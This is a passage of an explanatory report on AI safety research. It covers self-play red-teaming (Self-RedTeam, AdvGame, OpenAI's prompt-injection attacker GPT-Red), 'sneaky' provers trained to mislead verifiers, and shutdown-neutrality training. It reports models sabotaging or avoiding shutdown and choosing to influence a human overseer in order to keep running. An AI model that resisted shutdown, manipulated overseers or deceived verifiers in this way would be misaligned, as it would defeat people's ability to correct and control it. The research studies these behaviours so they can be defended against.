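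The rewards aren't entirely zero-sum, either. Both roles earn a bonus for presenting their reasoning and answer in the required format, and the attacker earns another if its rewrite stays as harmful or as harmless as the original request. When the two roles' rewards are added together, the rewards for winning and losing cancel out and only these bonuses remain. A model maximizing that total would try to earn the bonuses but would have no reason to prefer either side winning, which is one reason copies of a model might cooperate across roles.

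### What Self-RedTeam changed

The researchers tested Self-RedTeam on five models, one of which had its safety training removed beforehand. For comparison, they trained the same models only as defenders, against a fixed set of requests. Training for both versions in the table below also included ordinary helpful answers. The percentages are the share of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, that got a harmful answer. The last column is the number of measures of safe refusal, out of nine, on which self-play did better than defender-only training.

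| Model | Before | Defender only | Self-play | Measures on which self-play did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 7 |

Self-play made every model much safer than it had been. Its advantage over defender-only training is less certain. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak with all five models, but the training requests came from other parts of the same collection. Across all measures, it did worse than defender-only training more often than it did better for two of the five models.

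Attackers that could adapt to the trained model still succeeded often. With one method that spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, the success rate fell from 76% to 66% for the largest Qwen model and from 88% to 80% for the middle one.

Self-play alone made the largest Qwen model safer but less helpful. Its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Also training it to give ordinary answers raised the win rate to 38.1%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was then 37.2%, compared with 27.2% for self-play alone.

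The clearest benefit was more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. An attacker can keep exploiting the same weakness in a fixed defender, but a defender that learns will fix it. However, when the model couldn't reason privately before each move, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, so the swap alone doesn't explain the variety.

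### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one model in two opposed roles, assigned by chance. They wanted solutions to school math problems that people could check easily. A prompt tells a large model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky, with each role equally likely. In both roles the prover should convince a much smaller model, the verifier, using a correct solution if it is helpful and a wrong one if it is sneaky.

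The reward that worked best was

R = S·c·v if v > 0, and −1 otherwise

S is +1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky one, c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and v is the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions.

This is nearly the same as the randomized reward S·v(o). The rewards for a convincing solution cancel across the two roles, but the penalty for failing to convince remains because it is the same in both. Before the prover learns its role, it therefore has a reason to be convincing but not to be right. It becomes accurate in the helpful role only because it knows its role.

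Only the verifier has an incentive to be accurate that doesn't depend on a role. Training rewards it for ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, which requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where such answers are hard to get.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. People given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, though the second result came from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover remained less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer.

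The roles seemed to interfere with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky one. Sharing weights could also have held back the sneaky prover, making the verifier look stronger than it was. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that were only sneaky, and these also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds.

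A verifier can also learn to tell which role wrote a solution. With a different reward, which put correctness ahead of persuasion, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell good solutions from bad by style without learning to check the mathematics. A verifier trained this way would be of little use against a mistake written in the helpful role's style.

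### Separate players

Later designs gave each role its own model. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe one such design, AdvGame, first released in December 2025, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that sharing weights mixes up the two goals and lets each role's training affect the other, so the attacker might even learn to refuse to attack. Llama 3.1 8B did refuse because of its existing safety training, so they used a copy with that training removed as the attacker. They also argue that any model that can write harmful attacks on request is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

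AdvGame isn't zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues point out that if the attacker's reward were the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

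They tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, another public test. (The judge differed from the one in the Self-RedTeam experiments, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
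| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame, no averaging over recent versions | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| AdvGame, closest to Self-RedTeam's training method | 14.9% | 22.3% |

AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam, but separate weights may not be the main reason. In the full version of AdvGame, the judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, and the models that play the games are running averages of their recent versions. Removing either feature did more damage than stopping the attacker from improving. The version closest to Self-RedTeam, which still had separate players and AdvGame's rewards for the attacker, was only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sharing weights.

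AdvGame's defender also refused more harmless requests. It complied with 94.4% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam and 100% for the original model. With Llama the figures were 69.9%, 72.8% and 98.8%, so both methods made that model refuse far too much.

OpenAI used separate attacker and defender models on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. OpenAI calls the training self-play, although GPT-Red's opponents were other models. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the later training stages of a recent GPT-5 model.

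In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI says it keeps the attacker separate from released models for security. The training deliberately gives GPT-Red malicious abilities, and OpenAI doesn't want outsiders to have them.

The rewards in *GPT-Red* are typically asymmetric. The attacker has to achieve a specified harmful goal within the rules, while the defender has to resist the attack and finish its user's task. If the defender ignores the planted instruction but fails at the task, both players can end up without a reward.

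In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI fixed this by training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. An attacker trained against defenders that weren't updated did well against them but worse against new ones. This agrees with the Self-RedTeam result on variety, but here the attacker and defender had separate weights. Variety seems to depend on facing opponents that change or differ from one another, which doesn't require one model to play both roles.

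In scenarios unlike those it had trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. The gains carried over less fully to attacks, tasks and domains that OpenAI had kept out of training, where GPT-5.6's defense success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

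### Where the attack skill ends up

Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles to avoid training and storing a second. Its full training run took 44–48% longer than defender-only training, measured before practice on ordinary answers was added to either, and needed no extra memory. The attacker also improves along with the defender, so the practice doesn't become too easy.

Using one model for both roles also means there is no separate attacker model to steal. But it puts the attack skill inside the model that everyone uses. Training rewards that model for attacking under one set of instructions and for answering safely under another. Only the prompt separates the two roles, so a user who writes something like the attacker's instructions might get the model to attack. Self-RedTeam's low rates of harmful answers don't rule this out, because they were measured with the model in its defender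 role.

The defender can also learn to rely on cues. If the attacker's rewritten requests have a recognizable style, the defender may be careful only when it notices that style. Self-RedTeam guards against the simplest version of this by having the attacker rewrite harmless requests as well, so the style alone doesn't show that a request is harmful. A person could still get a harmful request past the defender by writing it in a completely different style.

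The two roles also start out unequal. A model that has already had safety training is practiced at defending but reluctant to attack, and further training in refusal may make it more reluctant. Giving it equal practice in both roles doesn't correct this, because the defender would be practicing against weak attacks.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by training two copies of the same model separately, one as attacker and one as defender, as Paulus and colleagues did with Qwen. The copies start with equal abilities, and each can specialize without affecting the other. Because neither copy changes sides, each learns to favor its own, but developers need to release only the defender.

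## Can randomized rewards make an agent neutral between outcomes?

Developers want an attacker or a defender to favor its own side. But they want a system that they may have to switch off to be neutral about shutdown, because a system with a stake in staying on has a reason to resist. Shutdown is an outcome, like a drug passing its trial, and researchers have proposed rewards that would make a system neutral about it.

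With a randomized reward, a coin flip sets the sign of the reward, so an outcome is worth nothing on average before the flip. Two other proposals are easy to confuse with this one. A compensating reward gives the system extra reward when the less valuable outcome happens, which makes both outcomes worth the same without changing the sign. A reward that penalizes repetition teaches the system to make its own choices at random.

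### Paying the difference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, guarded by a person who can detonate explosives if it misbehaves. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it probably wouldn't seize the detonator, because a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler and less likely to fail.

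Armstrong's method uses a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, to decide whether the explosion happens. Applied to shutdown, it replaces the AI's original utility u with a new one, v:

v = u if the AI keeps running

v = u − U(off) + U(on) if it shuts down

U(on) and U(off) are the average utilities of running and shutting down, given everything that has happened up to the chance event.

Suppose the drug adviser expects 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. At even odds, it expects 6 points. If it could raise its chance of running to 90%, it would expect 9.2, so it would give up to 3.2 points to tamper with the draw. The compensation adds 8 points to the shutdown branch, so both branches are worth 10 and the adviser gains nothing by tampering.

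Unlike a randomized reward, this works whatever the odds. It also doesn't change the adviser's other preferences, so within each branch the adviser still prefers more points to fewer. Developers don't need to understand the original utility function, as long as they can modify it.

### What compensation makes an agent ignore

The compensation depends on everything that happened before the draw, including what the adviser did. This gives the adviser strange incentives:

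| What the adviser does before the draw | Value if it keeps running | Value if it shuts down | Average at even odds | Value in either branch after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Saves its records for a successor | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Bets on staying on, to win 1 or lose 100 | 11 | −98 | −43.5 | 11 |

Compensation leads the adviser to accept the bet and leave its records unsaved, when it would otherwise do the opposite. The compensation increases to offset anything the adviser loses in the shutdown branch, so only the running branch affects its choices.

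*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a general problem with this kind of compensation, citing a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others. The agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. If the off switch broke and repairing it took 0.1 points of effort, the adviser would leave it broken. If the adviser built a helper program, it would have no reason to put effort into making the helper obey the switch.

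An AI that can rewrite itself might also get around the compensation. Armstrong expected it to keep the compensation in most cases, but warned that it might, for instance, start to value misbehaving more in situations where the chance event never happens.

Compensation would be a particularly bad way to remove a forecaster's stake. Suppose that whenever the drug fails, developers adjust the adviser's Brier score to what the same forecast would have received if the drug had passed. A forecast of 0.7 then scores −0.09 and a forecast of 1.0 scores 0, whether or not the drug passes. The adviser no longer has a stake in the trial, but it does best by always saying that the drug is certain to pass, because the compensation removes the penalty for being wrong when the drug fails.

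### A reward for not repeating yourself

Thornley and colleagues try to make agents neutral by changing what the agents have preferences about. Their condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST prefers some histories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two histories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behavior. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

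To train such an agent, they use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays a series of rounds in identical environments, and can't tell which round it is in. In each round it collects coins and can choose how long the round lasts. For a coin of value c in round i, it earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, makes the best short round and the best long round worth the same. Because λ is between 0 and 1, the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

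Suppose that λ is 0.9, rounds can be short or long, and the agent always collects as much as it can. If it has chosen a long round every time so far, its next reward would be:

| Round | Reward for another long round | Reward for a short round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Four long rounds earn 3.70 in total. Strict alternation would earn 4.11, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it did before. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one-half in every round, which earns 4.01 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more rounds, a policy that maximizes this reward chooses all the available lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

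They measure the two parts of this behavior separately. If p(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l, then

neutrality = −Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l)

usefulness = Σ p(l) · (average coins collected at length l) / (most coins available at length l)

With two round lengths, neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each equally often and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long round and takes the 3 has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0. An agent that splits its choices evenly, taking the best coin in long rounds but a coin worth 1 in short rounds, has a usefulness of 0.75 and a neutrality of 1.

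### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on very simple agents that moved around a small grid. In the main test, a round ended after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button nearly every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The researchers tested each agent in the same grid where it had trained.

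In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in grids that weren't used in training.

| Agents | Neutrality: ordinary reward | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: ordinary reward | Usefulness: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, familiar grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural networks (PPO), new grids | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
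| Neural networks (A2C), new grids | 0 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The networks trained with the ordinary reward were more useful than the DReST networks in the training grids but less useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training grids too closely. DReST didn't slow the networks down, even though they had to repeat each grid 32 times.

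Outside a gridworld, developers usually won't know m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out. They used a grid where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But 0.5 is a weak result, since an agent can score that while choosing the same length 89% of the time.

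### Why random choice shouldn't mean random resistance

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between short and long histories won't necessarily resist shutdown about half the time. In their view, a capable agent in the real world never chooses between a certain short history and a certain long one. Resisting might give it a 99% chance of a long history and complying a 1% chance, but both lengths remain possible whatever it does. It is choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths, and POST alone doesn't determine how it will choose.

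Their argument therefore needs a further principle, which they illustrate with an ice-cream shop. A wheel picks your free flavor, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't pay. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths of history shouldn't use resources to make one length more likely. Resisting shutdown almost always takes some time, energy or computing power, so the agent won't resist.

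Thornley and colleagues argue that advanced agents should satisfy this principle because violating it is wasteful. If an agent chooses at random when choosing requires no sacrifice, but makes sacrifices to change the odds in other cases, it could have shifted the odds without sacrifice by choosing differently in the first kind of case. Training tends to remove such waste. They still call the argument "somewhat speculative," and it doesn't cover resistance that requires no sacrifice from the agent.

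With some further conditions, the agent would maximize its expected utility while treating the probability of each shutdown time as fixed. This avoids two of the problems with compensation. At fixed even odds, the adviser would save its records, because 7.5 is more than 6, and it would refuse the bet. However, it still wouldn't repair a broken off switch, since the repair would take effort and change only the odds of shutdown.

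### Tests on language models

Cullen and colleagues also used DReST to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 test questions, the model chose the long history 436 times and the short one 564 times, and always took the better coin. The same model trained with an ordinary reward chose the long history every time.

They then gave both versions 100 questions in which the model could keep running longer by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary version chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%. This result is hard to interpret, because a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random would also choose this about 50% of the time. A neutral model should never have chosen to influence the overseer, because doing so lowered its reward at each possible run length.

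An expanded version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, includes a better test, in which two larger models trained on 2,048 questions about ordinary tasks, such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a short run and a long run, each with a better and a worse result. On new kinds of task, both models chose the short and long runs almost equally often and nearly always chose the better result.

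The models then answered 500 questions in which they could accept a lower-scoring result to change the odds of shutdown. In one, the model is drafting a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing these odds to 30% and 70%, but its drafts would then score only 3 and 8. Changing the odds raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score would do it, but a neutral model would not, because its draft would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

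| Model | Average probability of changing the odds: before DReST | After | Questions on which changing the odds was the likelier answer: before DReST | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

Both models ended well below 50%, so DReST did more than make them answer at random. But 30% is still far from the zero that the theory requires, and an agent that faced such a choice many times would eventually act.

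Further questions tested whether the models had learned neutrality or just to leave shutdown alone. A neutral model should change the odds of shutdown when doing so would improve its work at every possible shutdown time. Qwen favored doing so, but Llama was reluctant, which suggests that Llama had learned just to leave shutdown alone. The questions were all multiple-choice and stated the costs and probabilities, so they don't show how an agent would behave if it had to discover that it could delay its shutdown.

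### A tie or a gap

Random choice can mean that an agent values two options equally, which is indifference. It can also mean that the agent doesn't rank the options at all, which decision theorists call a preferential gap. To tell these apart, we can slightly improve, or "sweeten", one option. A person who is indifferent between two $20 bills will take the one that comes with an extra dollar. A person who can't choose between becoming a surgeon and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the surgeon's salary rises by a dollar.

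By this test, DReST produces gaps. In the experiments by Thornley and colleagues, agents chose at random between a long and a short history when each had a coin worth 1. They still chose at random when the long history's coin was worth 2, although they always preferred 2 to 1 within a long history. But these results came from separate agents, each trained in its own grid. The larger language models provide stronger evidence, because a single model answered all the questions and still split its choices about evenly when the long run offered a higher score.

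The difference matters because a real agent keeps finding ways to make one option more valuable. Suppose that an adviser values running and shutting down at exactly 10 points each. If it discovers a way to make running worth 10.1, it now prefers running and has a reason to resist shutdown. A one-time bonus of 8 points for shutdown wouldn't prevent this. Armstrong's compensation does, but only because it rises to match every improvement. If the adviser had a gap instead of a tie, it would still have no preference after this improvement, and no adjustment would be needed.

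Gaps can also lead an agent through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off, even though it has no preference against any of them. It might swap a long history worth 10 for a short one worth 7, then swap that for a long one worth 8. An agent trained to make a plan at the start and stick to it can avoid this.

### Is neutrality worth its cost?

The argument for gaps rests partly on a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The agent's preferences satisfy several standard consistency conditions, it plans by predicting its own later choices, and it cares about tampering with the button only for the consequences. Such an agent will always try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and will always try to cause a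 press if its preference is the reverse. Thorstad (2026) restates the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and disputes how much it shows about catastrophic risk.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to shut down. Suppose that the adviser expects 10 points from running and 2 from shutting down. It might infer from an urgent request that there is a 10% chance that running would cause a disaster worth −100. It would then expect −1 from running, so it would prefer to shut down. An agent might also care about honoring the request itself, just as Thorstad's dog, when told to, drops food it wants to eat. In that case, the assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering is false.

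Thornley could reply that he and his colleagues propose neutrality as a second line of defense, for agents whose goals have gone wrong. An agent that cared only about making paperclips wouldn't count a human disaster as a loss, so warning it about one would give it no reason to stop. Thorstad answers that this assumes an agent that cares almost nothing about what people want. Training may well fail to produce an agent that always does what we want, but that is a much smaller failure than producing one that hardly cares what we want.

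Thorstad discusses an experiment in which three of 13 models usually sabotaged or avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a later experiment by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in all three models tested. Much of the resistance may therefore come from ambiguous instructions, but current models' obedience in such tests is weak evidence about a future system pursuing an unwanted goal.

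Thorstad also objects that neutrality makes agents less capable. Suppose pressing the button lets an agent collect 1,000 coins instead of 1. An ordinary agent would press it every time, while a DReST agent would press it half the time and collect about 500 coins on average. The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss because it compares each round only with the best possible round of the same length.

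Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They expect a neutral agent to work well in practice, because it would treat its shutdown odds as fixed and do its best within them. In the mayor's speech example, however, leaving the odds alone means the agent accepts an expected score of 6.0 when it could have had 6.5. Developers could recover some of that difference by extending the run themselves, if they know that more time would help. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the overall loss in usefulness and to test whether neutrality is easier to instill than good goals. They hope it is, because developers can easily observe how long an agent runs.

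### Neutrality about a drug trial

The same idea could in principle remove a forecaster's stake in the outcome while keeping its incentive to be accurate. An adviser that treated the drug's chance of passing as fixed at 0.7 would report 0.7, even if publishing 0.9 would attract enough patients to make that forecast accurate. Neither a compensating reward nor a randomized Brier score achieves this.

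Training such an adviser would be harder than training an agent to be neutral about shutdown. DReST requires many rounds that the agent can't tell apart, in which it can bring about either outcome and developers can see which one it chose. Developers could arrange this in simulated trials, but the adviser would then have to stay neutral in real ones. It would also have to learn how to steer a trial, because DReST can teach an agent to choose evenly between two outcomes only if the agent can produce both.

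## Does the advocate have a favorite side of its own?

A coin flip balances the rewards that developers attach to each side, but it doesn't remove a preference that the system already has. If the adviser's early raters were hopeful drug executives, it may prefer that a drug pass even when it is assigned to argue that the drug will fail. Arguing can also create preferences. An adviser that argues at length for a drug might come to believe in the drug, even though it got that side by chance.

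### People who draw a side

The debating competitions that Schwardmann and colleagues studied are a good test of this second possibility, because every debater knows that the draw has nothing to do with who is right. At four tournaments, 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions. They had 15 minutes to prepare for each debate, with no research allowed, and filled in a survey just before it began. For one motion, the proposing side had to argue that the European Union's freedom of movement was regrettable. In the survey, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone, which, if true, would help the proposing side.

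Before the draw, the two groups had matching beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart on facts like this one, and each group leaned toward believing the facts that helped its side. They were also 5.9 points apart on whether the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate and a small one afterward. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory experiments.

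After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were 5.1 points on facts and 7.9 on confidence, and neither change was statistically significant. At the tournaments where the researchers asked again the next day, most of the factual gap remained.

Schwardmann and colleagues also paid the debaters for accuracy, using a version of the Brier score in which a better forecast gave a better chance of winning a prize. At two tournaments, they randomly set the prize at 5 or 50 euros. The gap on facts was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but that difference could be due to chance. If the debaters had only been pretending to believe in their side, the larger prize should have made more of them stop.

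Uneven preparation is part of the explanation. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance produced 14% of the gap on facts and 44% of the gap in confidence. The more experienced half of the debaters had a smaller factual gap, about 4 points compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased about which side would win.

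Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They*, surveyed students after moot court competitions at four American law schools. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favored the side they had been randomly assigned. By then they had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, so the bias might have taken weeks to develop.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) showed that advocates can become biased toward their side in less than an hour. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, made up of a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant and a judge. In most classes, students learned their roles, read for 15 to 30 minutes, argued for 10, then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. Half of the government's lawyers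 predicted a government win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. The gap between the two sets of lawyers was about the same in one class where students had their roles five days in advance.

Some students also saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, too small a difference to tell from chance. Spamann notes that people in an earlier experiment lost their bias after a more demanding exercise, writing down the weaknesses of their own case.

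It is unclear whether believing in a side helps an advocate win. Schwardmann and colleagues found slightly higher speaking scores for debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side, though the evidence was weak. Eigen and Listokin found that writing instructors rated their overconfident students as worse advocates.

A random draw balances these shifts across a group, since about as many people move one way as the other. But a client who asks a single advocate for an honest opinion gets one that is biased in a direction set by the draw.

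### Do language models drift too?

Language models change their stated views during a debate, but not always toward the side they argue. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. Each model defended its own starting view. Afterward, the researchers asked the models the original question again and checked what they would do in a matching practical situation.

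| Model | Changed its stated view after debating | Changed its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

These models moved toward their opponents' views, whereas the human debaters still disagreed after an hour of argument. The comparison is loose because the models were defending views they already held, while the people were assigned theirs at random. Still, an adviser that argues for a drug might become more doubtful about it during the debate.

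An experiment with essays comes closer to assigning the model a side. *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and others had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader, which the instructions called a separate task. The ratings moved toward the position the model had just argued. In 900 further conversations, the researchers either ordered the model to write one kind of essay or told it that it could choose. Banaji explains in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) that the choice was an illusion, since the model was also told which essay would be more helpful. The ratings moved further when the model was told it could choose.

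If that result holds up, it favors assigning sides, because a debater that picks its own answer would become more attached to it than one that had no say. But the result comes from one model writing about one politician. Psychologists long believed that people react the same way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a multi-laboratory repeat of a 1983 experiment that has now challenged that belief.

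Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offer a simpler explanation for the shift, which is that a language model's answer depends on all the text in the conversation so far. They repeated the first Putin experiment three times, and in half of the conditions the user supplied the essay instead of asking the model to write it. GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay whether the model wrote it or the user supplied it. Their experiments didn't vary whether the model had a choice, so they don't explain that part of the original result. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject the criticism and say that new data contradict it.

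The dispute matters less for an AI adviser with assigned sides, because any shift from arguing a side is confined to that conversation. Talking to a model doesn't change its weights, so each new conversation starts from the same place. Developers who want the adviser's own opinion of a drug can ask a fresh copy that hasn't argued about it, which a law school can't do with a student.

A reset doesn't help an adviser that has to keep its history, because its old arguments stay in its notes along with the data. Geng and colleagues measured views only immediately after each task, so we can't tell from their work how long such shifts would last in a system with a permanent memory.

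Unlike conversation, training changes a model's weights. Assigning the model both sides equally often removes one source of bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns equally from both. Suppose a judge favors good news and in 60% of debates decides that the drug will pass. If developers train the model only on winning speeches, it will train on three speeches in favor of drugs for every two against. Penalizing the losing speeches as well would rebalance the rewards.

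### Arguing against a belief

Preferences that training has put into the weights survive any reset. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, examined how a model's existing views affect its debating. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each of four models every question five times and treated the most common answer as that model's belief. They then dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, leaving 145.

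The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides of every question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Carro and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time.

| Model | Elo rating, both sides combined |
|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 |
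| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 |

Carro and colleagues rated each model separately on debates where it argued for what it believed and debates where it argued against it. All four models did better when arguing for what they believed. The same was true in consultancy, where a model argues alone.

Yet models' arguments against their own beliefs seemed better than their arguments for them. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments that the same model had written about the same question, one for its belief and one against, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to choose the argument against the belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged the arguments against a belief to be slightly more aggressive, picking them as the less attacking of the pair 46.4% of the time.

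Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they doubt that the comparison applies to AI systems. The judge's own opinions may be a better explanation. In the debates where both models spoke at the same time, the judge, Haiku, judged each question 24 times and chose the same answer in 84.5% of those judgments on average, no matter which model defended it. Carro and colleagues conclude that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

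Haiku probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs, since some questions had obvious answers, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A debater would then win more often on the side it believed, however well it argued. This would also account for the quality ratings, because a debater on the unpopular side has to work harder and still loses. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the debaters disagree with the judge.

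If a model argues more persuasively for the side it believes, random assignment can't remove that advantage from a debate between two copies, because both hold the same belief and whichever copy is assigned that side will be more persuasive. This helps the judge when the belief is correct, but when it is wrong, the true answer always gets the weaker advocate.

Letting a model choose its side wouldn't reliably reveal what it believes, either. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues asked models which side they wanted and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with their belief. The models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely chose the side they disagreed with when they were told nothing about the judge.

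### Losing on purpose

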